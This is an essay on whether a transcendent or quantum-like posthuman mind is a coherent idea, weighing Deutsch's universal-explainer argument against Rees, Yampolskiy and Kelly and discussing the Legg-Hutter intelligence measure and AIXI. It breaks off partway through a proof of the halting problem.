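# Whether a transcendent or quantum-like posthuman mind is a coherent idea

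## What people claim when they call a future mind transcendent

In writing about the future of intelligence, a transcendent mind is one that human reasoning could not follow, however hard people tried. Some authors expect such minds to emerge in machines, or in people whom technology has changed beyond recognition, and a few add that these minds would think in a quantum way. The term covers claims so different that evidence for one may not bear on another.

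The related terms "superintelligence" and "posthuman" have firmer definitions than "transcendent". *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A posthuman is a descendant of human beings, or of their technology, that is no longer human. Bostrom also requires a posthuman to have greater capacities than humans, but *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) does not. Neither term implies that humans could not understand such a being.

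"Quantum-like" is an established term in psychology for models of human judgement that use the mathematics of quantum probability without making any claim about quantum processes in the brain. The phrase "quantum-like posthuman mind" has no agreed meaning, so anyone who uses it should explain what they mean by it.

### The claim from Good to Shanahan

The modern discussion starts with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His definition compares performance and leaves open how the machine thinks. He expected the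 first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought that a theory of how groups of brain cells work together would explain part of its behaviour. He declined to guess the principles only of later machines, which other machines would design. Not knowing how those future designs would work is a much weaker claim than saying that no human could ever understand them.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that intelligence greater than human would end the human era and open a posthuman one, in which existing models of the world would no longer work. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge also distinguished two kinds of greater-than-human intelligence. Weak superhumanity is only faster thinking. His example is a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly,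 so that one week of their time gives the prisoner about 19,000 years to plan an escape. Strong superhumanity would require more than speed. Vinge illustrates this with a dog's mind run at very high speed, which would probably not arrive at any human insight even after living a thousand years as a dog.

The dog example shows that speed alone would not give a dog human insight. But the comparison assumes that humans stand to some possible mind as dogs stand to humans, which is the point in dispute. Vinge admits that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he offers some features: communication at far higher bandwidths than speech, pieces of a self that can merge or multiply, and a self-awareness that grows and shrinks to fit the problem at hand. These are strange, but he describes them in ordinary English, so they do not yet amount to a mind that humans cannot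 comprehend.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He left open what it runs on and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster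 or better at the tasks they can do.

Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, quality superintelligence is the one that sounds transcendent, and it is also the one that summaries of his work describe least consistently. *Quality superintelligence*, an EA Forum wiki entry, describes it as at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Grabowska and Gunia describe it as superior in quantity as well as quality, with some abilities that are "currently incomprehensible". The reading-group version refers to tasks that humans cannot do "in practice", but humans may be able to do such tasks with ten thousand more years, in which case quality superintelligence seems to differ little from speed superintelligence. According to the same summary, Bostrom holds that each of the three forms could eventually build the others, so all three could eventually do the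 same tasks, at least indirectly. This does not show that a mind able to build a quality superintelligence could also understand its thoughts.

In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), Murray Shanahan borrowed the term AI+ from the philosopher David Chalmers, who used it for an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Shanahan wanted a definition that relied less on a single scale of intelligence, so he stipulated in a footnote that a truly superior mind must not be attainable simply by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. This condition excludes Vinge's prisoner, a speed superintelligence, and a collective that grows only by adding members. It does not specify what would count, however, so it needs a positive candidate as well (Shanahan's own is a mind free of the metaphysical division between subject and object). The condition also depends heavily on his qualification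 that "larger" means larger in any relevant sense. If enough extra memory and time could substitute for every improvement in a mind's design, no mind would meet the condition.

The quantum version has a separate history. Grabowska and Gunia list authors who expect quantum computers to help bring about superintelligence, among them the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Roman Yampolskiy, and they trace the idea back to Bostrom's 1998 paper. That paper gives the idea little support. Bostrom says in a note on hardware that in the longer term one must consider "maybe quantum computing", and in the main text he calls it implausible that the brain uses quantum states for high-level thought. Grabowska and Gunia reject the expectation. They argue that part of its appeal comes from a mistaken belief that quantum computers can solve problems that are unsolvable for any ordinary computer.

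Vinge calls the arrival of superhuman minds "transcendental events", where philosophers would say "transcendent". In the usage that goes back to Immanuel Kant, "transcendent" describes what lies beyond the reach of human experience or thought, while "transcendental" describes a condition that any thought must meet to be a thought at all. The difference matters because transcendental conditions, if there are any, would bind a transcendent mind too. Shanahan relies on one when he says that any being capable of rationally investigating the world must work with some distinction between appearance and reality, a claim he applies to his AI+ as much as to human philosophers. If he is right, humans already know at least one thing about even the most alien investigator.

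### Turing machines and what they can compute

Several versions of the claim depend on what a mind could compute, and the standard way to make that exact is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of squares, as long as the work requires, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A fixed table lists, for each state and symbol under the head, which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. To add one to a binary number, the head starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve). Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can imitate any other Turing machine step by step when given a description of it on the tape. A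 universal machine can be very small. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) cites one with four states, six symbols and 22 instructions.

A function is computable if a single Turing machine, given any input, stops after finitely many steps with the right output. The definition sets no time limit, so a computation that takes trillions of years still counts. For any one yes-or-no question, there is trivially a machine that prints the correct answer, even if nobody knows which machine it is. The difficulty is in having one machine answer every question in an infinite family correctly, and Turing proved that for some families no such machine exists. The best known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. Computing something that no Turing machine can compute is called hypercomputation. Most computer scientists accept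 the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine could compute whatever a person could work out by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. It is a thesis, not a theorem, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea.

Whether minds are computable is a further question. Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program for a universal Turing machine, arguing that anyone who accepts materialism must accept that accurate software simulations of human minds are possible. But materialism implies only that the mind is physical. His conclusion also requires that a computer can simulate the relevant physics closely enough. Most people who write about superintelligence assume this, and they may well be right.

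### Five things the claim can mean

With these terms in hand, the claim that a future mind would be transcendent comes apart into at least five readings.

1. The mind does the same things as a human mind with more resources. Example: it finds in an afternoon a proof that would take a university's mathematicians a century.
2. It computes what humans cannot compute, given any amount of time and paper. Example: it solves the halting problem, with the right answer for every program.
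3. It has concepts that humans cannot acquire. Example: it explains how brains give rise to experience by means of an idea that no teaching could convey to a person, much as no teaching conveys prime numbers to a dog.
4. Nobody could interpret it at all. Example: it has beliefs and plans, yet no observer, with any amount of evidence about what it does, could work out a single one of them.
5. It is quantum, in its hardware or in its reasoning. Example: it runs on a quantum computer, or its judgements follow the rules of quantum probability whatever it runs on.

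One mind could fit several of these descriptions, but they do not imply one another, and much of the confusion in the subject comes from arguing for one and concluding another. A quantum computer may run some calculations far faster without supplying any concept that humans lack. A mind with concepts closed to humans might still compute only what a patient clerk could compute with enough paper. Good's reluctance to guess at the principles of later machines does not support any particular one of these descriptions, since people often cannot predict an invention that they understand once they see it.

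### When a reading has a coherent meaning

A reading is coherent if it meets three conditions. Its defender can say what would count for and against it. It does not already apply to human beings or trivial systems. And it keeps enough of the idea of a mind for the word "mind" to apply.

"Its thoughts would be beyond anything we can say" fails the first condition because it fits brilliant behaviour, stupid behaviour and silence equally well. "Nobody could predict everything it does" meets the first condition but fails the second, because it is also true of toddlers and lottery machines. The last condition requires that something of a mind remain, since things without minds can be incomprehensible too. The detailed motion of gas in a star is beyond anyone's grasp, for example, but we don't credit the star with deep thoughts. How much of a mind must remain is open to argument. Yampolskiy's requirements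 are modest. His working definition requires an instantiated intelligence with knowledge about its environment, and he considers only minds that actively interact with their surroundings and with other minds. Elsewhere in the same paper, he entertains the idea that a bare universal Turing machine is a type of mind, but then 22 instructions would be enough to qualify, and the word "mind" would be too broad to be of much use.

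Yampolskiy also offers an argument that we can use to test the conditions. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more. By the pigeonhole principle (if there are more letters than boxes and every letter goes in a box, some box holds at least two), a human mind cannot have a separate state for every state of the larger mind. He concludes that no human could ever fully understand it.

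The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion would also apply to things people easily understand. Bostrom's 1998 paper estimates that the brain has about 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and guesses that each synapse stores one byte. That comes to 500 terabytes, which is less than a large data centre stores. A counter that filled such a data centre and only added one to itself would have more possible states than the brain, on this estimate, yet any child who can count would understand it. The argument also has trouble with other people, because a person would have to use their whole brain to keep a separate state for every state of a neighbour's brain.

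The flaw in the argument is its use of "fully understood". A few pages later, Yampolskiy suggests a more useful measure, by which one mind understands another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. By that measure, a human can understand the counter, because a very short rule generates everything it does. A defender of the claim should therefore drop the count of states and argue that some possible mind has no description short enough for a human to use. This version has content, because finding a short, accurate description of the mind would count against it. A long failure to find one would count only a little in its favour, since no general method can compute the length of a thing's shortest description.

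A reading can meet the three conditions and still be false. The claim that a future mind solves the halting problem meets all three. One wrong verdict would refute it, and a long run of correct verdicts on very hard programs would be some evidence for it. As far as anyone knows, no human has this ability, and nothing in the description stops such a mind from having beliefs and aims. The claim is coherent, but there is currently no good reason to think that anyone could build such a mind. If a reading fails the conditions, its defender has not yet said anything definite enough to be false.

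## Whether more speed and memory could make a different kind of mind

The case for a difference in kind rests mostly on comparisons with animals, such as Vinge's dog, which gains no human insight however fast it thinks. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the science journalist John Horgan quotes the astronomer Martin Rees as saying that a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory and that some aspects of reality may lie beyond human brains in the same way. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, the podcaster Sam Harris (2016) suggests that an alien who came to teach us everything knowable might have no more success than a person who tried to teach a chicken quantum computing.

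The argument from the comparison with chimpanzees is roughly as follows. A chimpanzee cannot be taught quantum theory. People do learn it, so the obstacle must lie in the chimpanzee. Minds better than ours are possible. So some possible mind exceeds ours as ours exceeds a chimpanzee's, and it could grasp truths that we could not be taught.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Grandmasters are far better at chess than club players, yet a club player can usually follow a grandmaster's explanation of a move. To get from "better than us" to "as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees", we need some reason to think that a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans could occur again above us, since it might occur only once.

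### Deutsch's argument

That is the view of David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, takes up the worry that humans might one day be to machines as insects are to humans, and dismisses it in two sentences. With what he adds elsewhere, his argument has five steps:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Human brains are universal computers, so they can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory.
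3. People can make up any shortfall in speed or memory with technology.
4. So people can understand whatever any other mind can understand.
5. To insist that something would still be beyond us is to appeal to the supernatural.

Most people who write about superintelligence would accept the first two steps. Deutsch claims only that people can match other computers, so the argument doesn't cover problems that no Turing machine can solve.

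Deutsch told Harris that people have been adding to their speed and memory for thousands of years. Writing stores what a brain can't hold, language lets several people work on one problem, and brain implants may one day do more. He also doesn't think aliens could have a special organ of thought that such additions couldn't replicate. In *David Deutsch*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that any such organ would work by sending signals to the rest of the brain and changing the concentrations of chemicals there, and that an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job. He applies this even to love, saying that if someone were born without the part of the brain that love requires, the device would let that person feel it.

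Deutsch, quoted on the weblog Psybertron, calls the idea of beings who are to us as we are to animals "a belief in the supernatural". According to The Deep Dish's *Book Review The Beginning of Infinity*, his reasoning is that only God could impose arbitrary limits on what we can discover.

### Running a program by hand

Any program that an ordinary computer can run can be written as a table of rules, like the one for adding one to a binary number. A patient person with a pencil can then follow the rules one step at a time. If a superintelligence is such a program, a person can run it this way too.

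It is slow, though. At one step a second, a program of 10^12 steps takes about 32,000 years, while a processor that does three billion steps a second finishes it in less than six minutes. Someone who worked nonstop for eighty years would complete about 2.5 billion steps, which the processor does in under a second. Finishing the program would take about four hundred such people working one after another.

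Suppose the clerks finish, and the output is a correct explanation of something that no human has ever understood. Each clerk understood the rule for every step, but that doesn't mean any of them understood the explanation. Children often get the right answers in long division before they have any idea why it works. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing a word of the language. A common reply is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, book and paper does. Even if that reply is right, it doesn't help Deutsch, because the dispute was about what people could understand, not what a system with people among its parts could understand.

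Deutsch could give a better answer. He uses "thinking" only for processes that can create understanding, and the clerks' work is not thinking in that sense. His argument requires the brain itself to run the program as part of the person's own thought. The extra memory would have to connect to the brain so closely that the person could reason with its contents as we reason with what we remember.

This answer changes the claim, however. Rees was writing about human brains as they are. Deutsch's conclusion is now that humans could become something, perhaps a posthuman, that understands whatever a superintelligence understands. A believer in transcendent minds could readily accept this. How much Deutsch concedes depends on whether we think of the change as growth or as replacement. No five-year-old can follow group theory, but we don't call it inaccessible to children, because they grow into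 people who can learn it. Someone whose brain doubled in capacity over forty years, with no break in memory or character, seems to have grown in much the same way. If engineers added a million times the brain's capacity overnight, it would be much less clear that the original person had come to understand anything.

### Finite memory and short lives

A universal Turing machine has as much tape as it needs. Brains and computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking none of them is universal. The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes this objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, arguing that all computation is equivalent only if we ignore time and memory, which we can't do in real life.

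Deutsch accepts that human computation has limits, and told Patel that he does not really mean "any" when he says we could run any program. The two of them would probably be dead in a hundred years, so they could have only so many conversations, and some versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. He argues that such limits all come down to speed and memory, and that people could raise both to the level of any other being. When Patel suggested that the finite matter in our part of the universe might cap all computation, Deutsch replied that cosmology changes too quickly to settle this, and that such a cap would come from the universe, not from human hardware in particular.

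I think this is a good but limited reply to Kelly's objection. Superintelligences are finite too, so our lack of infinite tape does not put them above us.

The harder problem is that storing information on paper is different from holding it in mind. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts the seven or so items that people can hold in short-term memory with a machine that holds a trillion. An idea might make sense only to a mind that could hold a thousand of its parts at once, and notes would not help a reader who can hold only seven. People get around this limit by grouping many items into one. For example, a mathematician can use a single letter for a table of a million numbers and reason about the table without holding the numbers in mind. But this works only when a short definition can capture the table's structure, and nobody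 has shown that every worthwhile idea can be condensed this way.

Brain implants would let people keep up with faster machines if they arrived in time. Harris doubts that they would, because building a superintelligence may be easier than learning how to connect anything to a brain, and we might even need the superintelligence to tell us how. Deutsch answered that machines able to get far ahead of us in minutes would come after slower ones, and that people could use the slower technology to keep up. He may be wrong about the order, in which case people would be left behind in practice, but that would not show that they could never catch up.

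### Why a universal brain is not enough

The most revealing part of the interview with Harris concerns chimpanzees. Deutsch guesses that a chimpanzee's brain has enough speed and memory to be a person's. With very fine surgery on its neurons, he says, someone could implant the knowledge of how to learn a language, and the animal would then be able to create knowledge as humans do. (He adds that the operation would presumably be very immoral.)

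If that is right, chimpanzees have universal brains but still don't understand quantum theory. To understand it, a universal brain also needs the right program, and Rees can argue that humans may lack some program that another mind has, just as chimpanzees lack ours. The theory of computation doesn't rule this out. Under that theory, our brains could run the missing program if somebody installed it, but a chimpanzee's brain could also run ours.

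Deutsch's argument therefore depends on a claim about software, that people are universal explainers who already have the program needed to create any explanation. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all new knowledge comes from guessing and then criticising the guesses, and that every thinking being must create it in fundamentally the same way. On this view, the ability to explain does not come in degrees, so no one can have more of it than we do.

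Patel offered Deutsch a possible counterexample to the idea that creativity is all or nothing. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a worktop and jump on the handle. This looks like a guess followed by a test, which would be a limited form of creativity. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for coping with unfamiliar surroundings, such as undergrowth, and that the same program happens to work on doors. He said that a dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself, because it has no idea of making things temporarily worse in order to get out, and that only people tell each other stories about a wolf that almost ate them.

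This explains how a cat could open a door without creativity, but it does not show that limited creativity is impossible. A program would have limited creativity if it guessed that some straight line fits a set of measurements, tested each guess and threw out the failures. However long it ran, it would never discover that planets move in ellipses. People can notice that straight lines aren't working and try curves. They have widened their stock of ideas like this many times, which is evidence for Deutsch's view. But nobody knows whether they could always do it, as "universal" requires.

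A universal guesser could work by brute force, writing out every possible text in order until it produced any explanation that can be written down. But with an alphabet of thirty symbols, there are more than 10^147 texts of a hundred characters, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Someone would also have to recognise the right text, and a reader without the necessary ideas would discard it with the rest.

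So universal computation, which computer scientists understand very well, is different from universal explanation, which is a conjecture about human beings. The conjecture may be true, but Turing's work on computation doesn't support it.

### Evolution and slow learners

Horgan argues against the conjecture on biological grounds. He writes in Scientific American that, according to science, we are animals shaped by natural selection to reproduce, not to understand black holes or protein folding. He thinks denying this is less rational than accepting it. He also thinks physics is already reaching the limits of what we can understand. Quantum theory predicts experimental results superbly, but it doesn't make sense to most physicists, and nobody has been able to tell him what a string in string theory is.

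Deutsch's essay offers an answer to the evolutionary point. Our ancestors learned to make fires and clothes by copying one another, and no one can copy a complicated new skill without guessing what each action is for. To learn fire-making from someone who cuts a groove in a piece of wood and gathers kindling, a child has to work out what the groove is for. Most first guesses are wrong, so the child also needs a way to correct them. Deutsch suggests that selection favoured people who were good at preserving their culture, and that this required a general ability to create explanations. He thinks people then used this ability almost entirely for copying, which would explain why there was hardly any progress for hundreds of thousands of years.

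The story is speculative, but it shows what is wrong with Horgan's inference. A trait can have uses that selection did not favour it for, such as playing the piano. Still, Deutsch has only explained how a general ability might have arisen, and an ability good enough for learning to make fire might be very general without being unlimited. Confusion about quantum theory doesn't settle the matter either, because we would expect it whether we had reached a limit or the subject was unfinished.

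Patel's more awkward objection was that many people seem unable to learn what others already know. He said that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, meaning that they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. If they could not explain quantum computing either, then people are not all universal explainers, and there are gaps among humans as well as between humans and chimpanzees.

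Deutsch allowed that brain damage can leave someone unable to do such things. But he said that for a group as large as 24 per cent, the cause must be software. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want to enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's relatives were forced to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. A person who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear rather than logic could come to understand quantum computing, but would have to take on much of a culture first.

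Patel challenged Deutsch with studies of identical twins adopted by different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, he said, nearly as closely as one person's scores on different days. We would expect this if hardware mattered. Deutsch answered that parents might be unknowingly responding to some feature that identical twins share and that no researcher has thought to measure.

That answer is weak by Deutsch's own standards. He dismisses unknown limits on human understanding because nobody has explained what they are or why they exist, yet here he relies on an unknown feature himself. Patel has the stronger argument on this point. But the twin studies don't refute Deutsch's main claim, because they compare people who had ordinary schooling and ordinary lives. Someone who needs ten times as long as a physics student to learn quantum computing might give up early for good reasons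 and still be able to learn it. Refuting Deutsch would require people who never learned it despite having healthy brains, a desire to learn, excellent teachers and all the time they could use, and no one has run that experiment.

### The appeal to the supernatural

Deutsch's charge that his opponents believe in the supernatural rests on a more general principle. He told Harris that, with the right knowledge, people can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid. If people always failed at something even with complete knowledge, he argued, their failure would be a regularity in nature, and some law would explain it.

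Harris wondered whether this was a trick of definition. He imagined two skilled surgeons on an island where everything has the consistency of soft cheese. They have all the knowledge they need to operate on a friend with appendicitis, but they can't do it. Deutsch agreed, and said that the laws of physics impose this restriction on people in a particular place with particular materials.

If so, Rees can say that the way human brains happen to work may keep us from some ideas, much as the cheese keeps the surgeons from operating. Such a limit would be no more supernatural than the chimpanzee's limits, which we expect biology to explain. Deutsch's charge is fair against someone who thinks that some events have no explanation, but Rees suggests only that some explanations might be available to other minds and not to ours. The philosopher Colin McGinn defends a limit of this kind for the problem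 of consciousness, and he takes it to be entirely natural.

Deutsch put the point more carefully to Patel, admitting that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble. But he objected that people who call a problem insoluble rarely explain why, and that without an explanation one could say the same of anything. One might as well claim that a robot with a prepared script had replaced Patel a minute ago. Mathematicians, by contrast, can prove that some propositions are undecidable. Even then, Deutsch said, we can often understand what we can't compute. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, we would write it as f(x) and study its properties.

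This is a reasonable demand to make of anyone who says that people will never solve a particular problem. It is much less effective against someone who says only that such problems may exist. We have no good explanation of where our limits lie, if we have any, or of why we would have none.

### Weaker and stronger machines

Yampolskiy defends the opposite conclusion, that people could not understand some decisions of a superintelligence even if it explained them. He calls a decision incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. His most technical argument starts from the standard result that simpler machines can't recognise every pattern that more complex ones can. For example, a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory, can't tell whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long expression match. To check a row of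 opening brackets followed by closing ones, it must keep count of the opening ones, and with a hundred states it loses count before the hundred-and-first. A machine that can also store symbols on a stack and remove them again can do this check, but harder patterns require more powerful machines, up to the Turing machine. Yampolskiy suggests that people are limited in the same way compared with superintelligent machines.

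These machines differ in their memory, and a person can add memory with pencil and paper. Someone who makes a mark for each opening bracket and crosses one out for each closing bracket can check whether the brackets match in an expression of any length. With unlimited paper, the same person can do anything a Turing machine can, so no superintelligence that runs on an ordinary computer belongs to a higher class. Yampolskiy concedes that, given infinite time, people and these machines are in the same class in theory. But he claims that in practice a trillion items in short-term memory might as well be infinitely many. This would make a superintelligence a mind like ours with far more resources.

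Using paper also counters Yampolskiy's older argument that some minds have too many states for a human mind to match. A single page with room for 2,000 characters can be in more than 10^2900 different states, and a person can always take another page. The superintelligence can take more paper too, so neither has a lead in principle. But paper can't put the contents of all those pages into the person's head at once. Yampolskiy may well be right on that narrower point, for the same reason that the clerks could run a program without understanding it.

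His other arguments are less persuasive. He predicts a barrier at any concept that would take an IQ above 250 to grasp, since no one has ever scored that high. But IQ tests rank people against each other. On the usual scale, about one person in 10^23 would score 250 or higher, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. Nobody knows what it would mean for a concept to require such a score.

Yampolskiy also argues from compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full record of how the system reached its decision, and some strings of digits have no shorter description. (There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so at least one string of each length has no shorter description.) Some decisions might therefore have no explanation that is both complete and short. This is true, but such a decision would have no short explanation for anybody. Yampolskiy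 accepts that another AI would face the same problem, and that a system might not understand its own decisions. He also points out that people can't explain how they recognise faces. If incomprehensibility in his sense limits machines as well as people, and applies to human abilities too, it does not distinguish a mind that transcends ours.

### Minds that do not fit on a ladder

Kelly denies that minds form a ladder, with chimpanzees below us and room for something above, as the discussion so far has assumed. In The Technium he asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, and says that no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is poor at most of what we do well. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He argues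 that future machines would be more alien than superior, and that no single machine would do everything better than we do, because engineers always face trade-offs.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reach a similar view with more care. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them against each other, so equally plausible formulas could give the same system very different scores. They propose replacing a single ranking with a distinction between familiar intelligence, which resembles ours, and strange intelligence, which doesn't. A mind can be outwardly familiar, when it behaves as we do, or inwardly familiar, when it works by the same mechanisms. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI systems are the strangest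 intelligences we have encountered so far. They do some things far better than people and fail at others in ways that few people would.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Changes too small for a person to see can make a classifier give a completely wrong label, and critics have taken this as proof that it understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that classifiers respond consistently to features of the data that people can't see. They argue that a strange mistake on one task doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that we lack it. By the same reasoning, they say, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the wide range of abilities that usually goes with such a score in a person.

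This seriously weakens the chimpanzee analogy, because if there is no single scale of intelligence, "as far above us as we are above chimpanzees" does not specify a level that a mind could reach. But minds can sometimes be ranked without a scale. If a person is better than a squirrel at algebra but worse at remembering hiding places, which of them is smarter depends on how much weight we give each task. A third mind that beat both of them at both tasks would rank above them whatever weights we chose. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is close to this, since it requires far better performance than ours in virtually all domains of interest. Kelly is therefore wrong to call the idea meaningless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict only that a mix of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely, and do not claim that the idea is meaningless.

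Kelly's remarks about time also suggest a way more memory could change how a mind works. A machine with enough storage could multiply ten-digit numbers by looking up each answer in a table of nearly 10^20 entries, while a person has to calculate it. Both get the same results, and the difference in method comes entirely from memory. Yet we easily understand how the table works, so a different method need not be hard to understand. Kelly's list of possible minds ends with one that uses quantum computing and has a logic "not understandable to us", but he gives no reason why we couldn't understand it.

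One view goes further than Kelly and holds that the "super" in superintelligence refers only to better equipment. The advantages people usually cite are faster processing, larger memory and the ability to copy knowledge between systems. On this view, they would increase how much a mind can do without changing the kind of thing it does, just as a crane lifts more than a person can but is still lifting. The strongest version claims that there are only a few basic ways for any mind to deal with a problem, that humans already have all of them, and that a machine's supposed insight would be noise if no human could ever follow it.

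The part about equipment fits most of the examples, including Vinge's prisoner and Yampolskiy's trillion items. The bolder part fails because even with a complete list of basic operations, we would know very little about what a mind could build from them. A small universal Turing machine has only a few rules, but they are enough to run every program anyone has ever run, from the trivial to the barely intelligible. Whether humans could follow an insight is also a poor test of whether it is more than noise, since chimpanzees can't follow quantum theory.

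## Limits that would bind any mind

Calling a future mind "without limit" could mean that it would know everything and be able to do anything, or that it would belong to a series in which engineers could always build a better mind. Every mind in such a series could still be limited, just as every counting number is finite even though there is no largest one.

### A score for intelligence

Whether intelligence has a ceiling depends on how we measure it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is a correct way to weigh different goals and environments against each other, but there is a well-known proposal for doing so. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

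Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all environments that a Turing machine can compute and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Chance is allowed, as long as the probabilities are computable.
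- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, on some fixed universal Turing machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a very short program can print it.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. If one environment takes ten more bits to describe than another, it gets about a thousandth of the weight. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very badly because chess is a single, fairly complicated environment, and Deep Blue can't exploit even the most obvious patterns in any other. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward would score higher.

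The weighting comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also fits these numbers but gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter think that an intelligent agent should bet on 10, even though the bet will sometimes lose. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will say yes without hesitation, but this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots them. A player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have said no and lived.

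*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects this use of Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The choice of universal machine is also a problem, since a machine with a built-in command for chess would make chess a very simple environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, concedes that this choice may matter in practice, although theorists often ignore it because switching machines changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount.

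Whichever machine we choose, the weights add up to no more than 1, and the total reward in any environment is at most 1. No agent can therefore score above 1, so infinite intelligence is impossible on this scale.

AIXI, which Hutter defined before he and Legg devised the measure, is the agent π with the highest possible score, Υ(π). It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis, giving more credence to simpler ones. After each observation, it shifts credence towards the hypotheses that predicted that observation. Before each action, it considers every possible future under every remaining hypothesis and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

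No program can do everything AIXI's definition requires. Finding K(μ) means ruling out the shorter programs that fail to describe μ. Some of those programs keep running without producing anything, and no general method can determine whether they ever will. AIXI is therefore clearly defined but impossible to build.

Programs can approximate AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues say that some of them are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, although brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for steady gains. The score also needs approximating before anyone can use it as a test, and Legg and Veness (2011) set out to do this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Minds we could build would then be like the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, which has no last member but never gets past 1.

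Even AIXI would not be omniscient. It starts out knowing nothing about which environment it is in, and it would presumably say yes to the thirteenth note like any other intelligent player. It also considers only computable environments and is not computable itself, so it can't consider a world that contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues describe recent work that extends the theory to agents that are part of their own environment.

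### Computability

The reason AIXI can't run on any computer is closely related to the halting problem, which no program can solve. The proof begins by supposing that a program, H, can always determine correctly whether any given program would stop on any given input. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H's output is "it stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H's output is "it runs forever", D stops at once.

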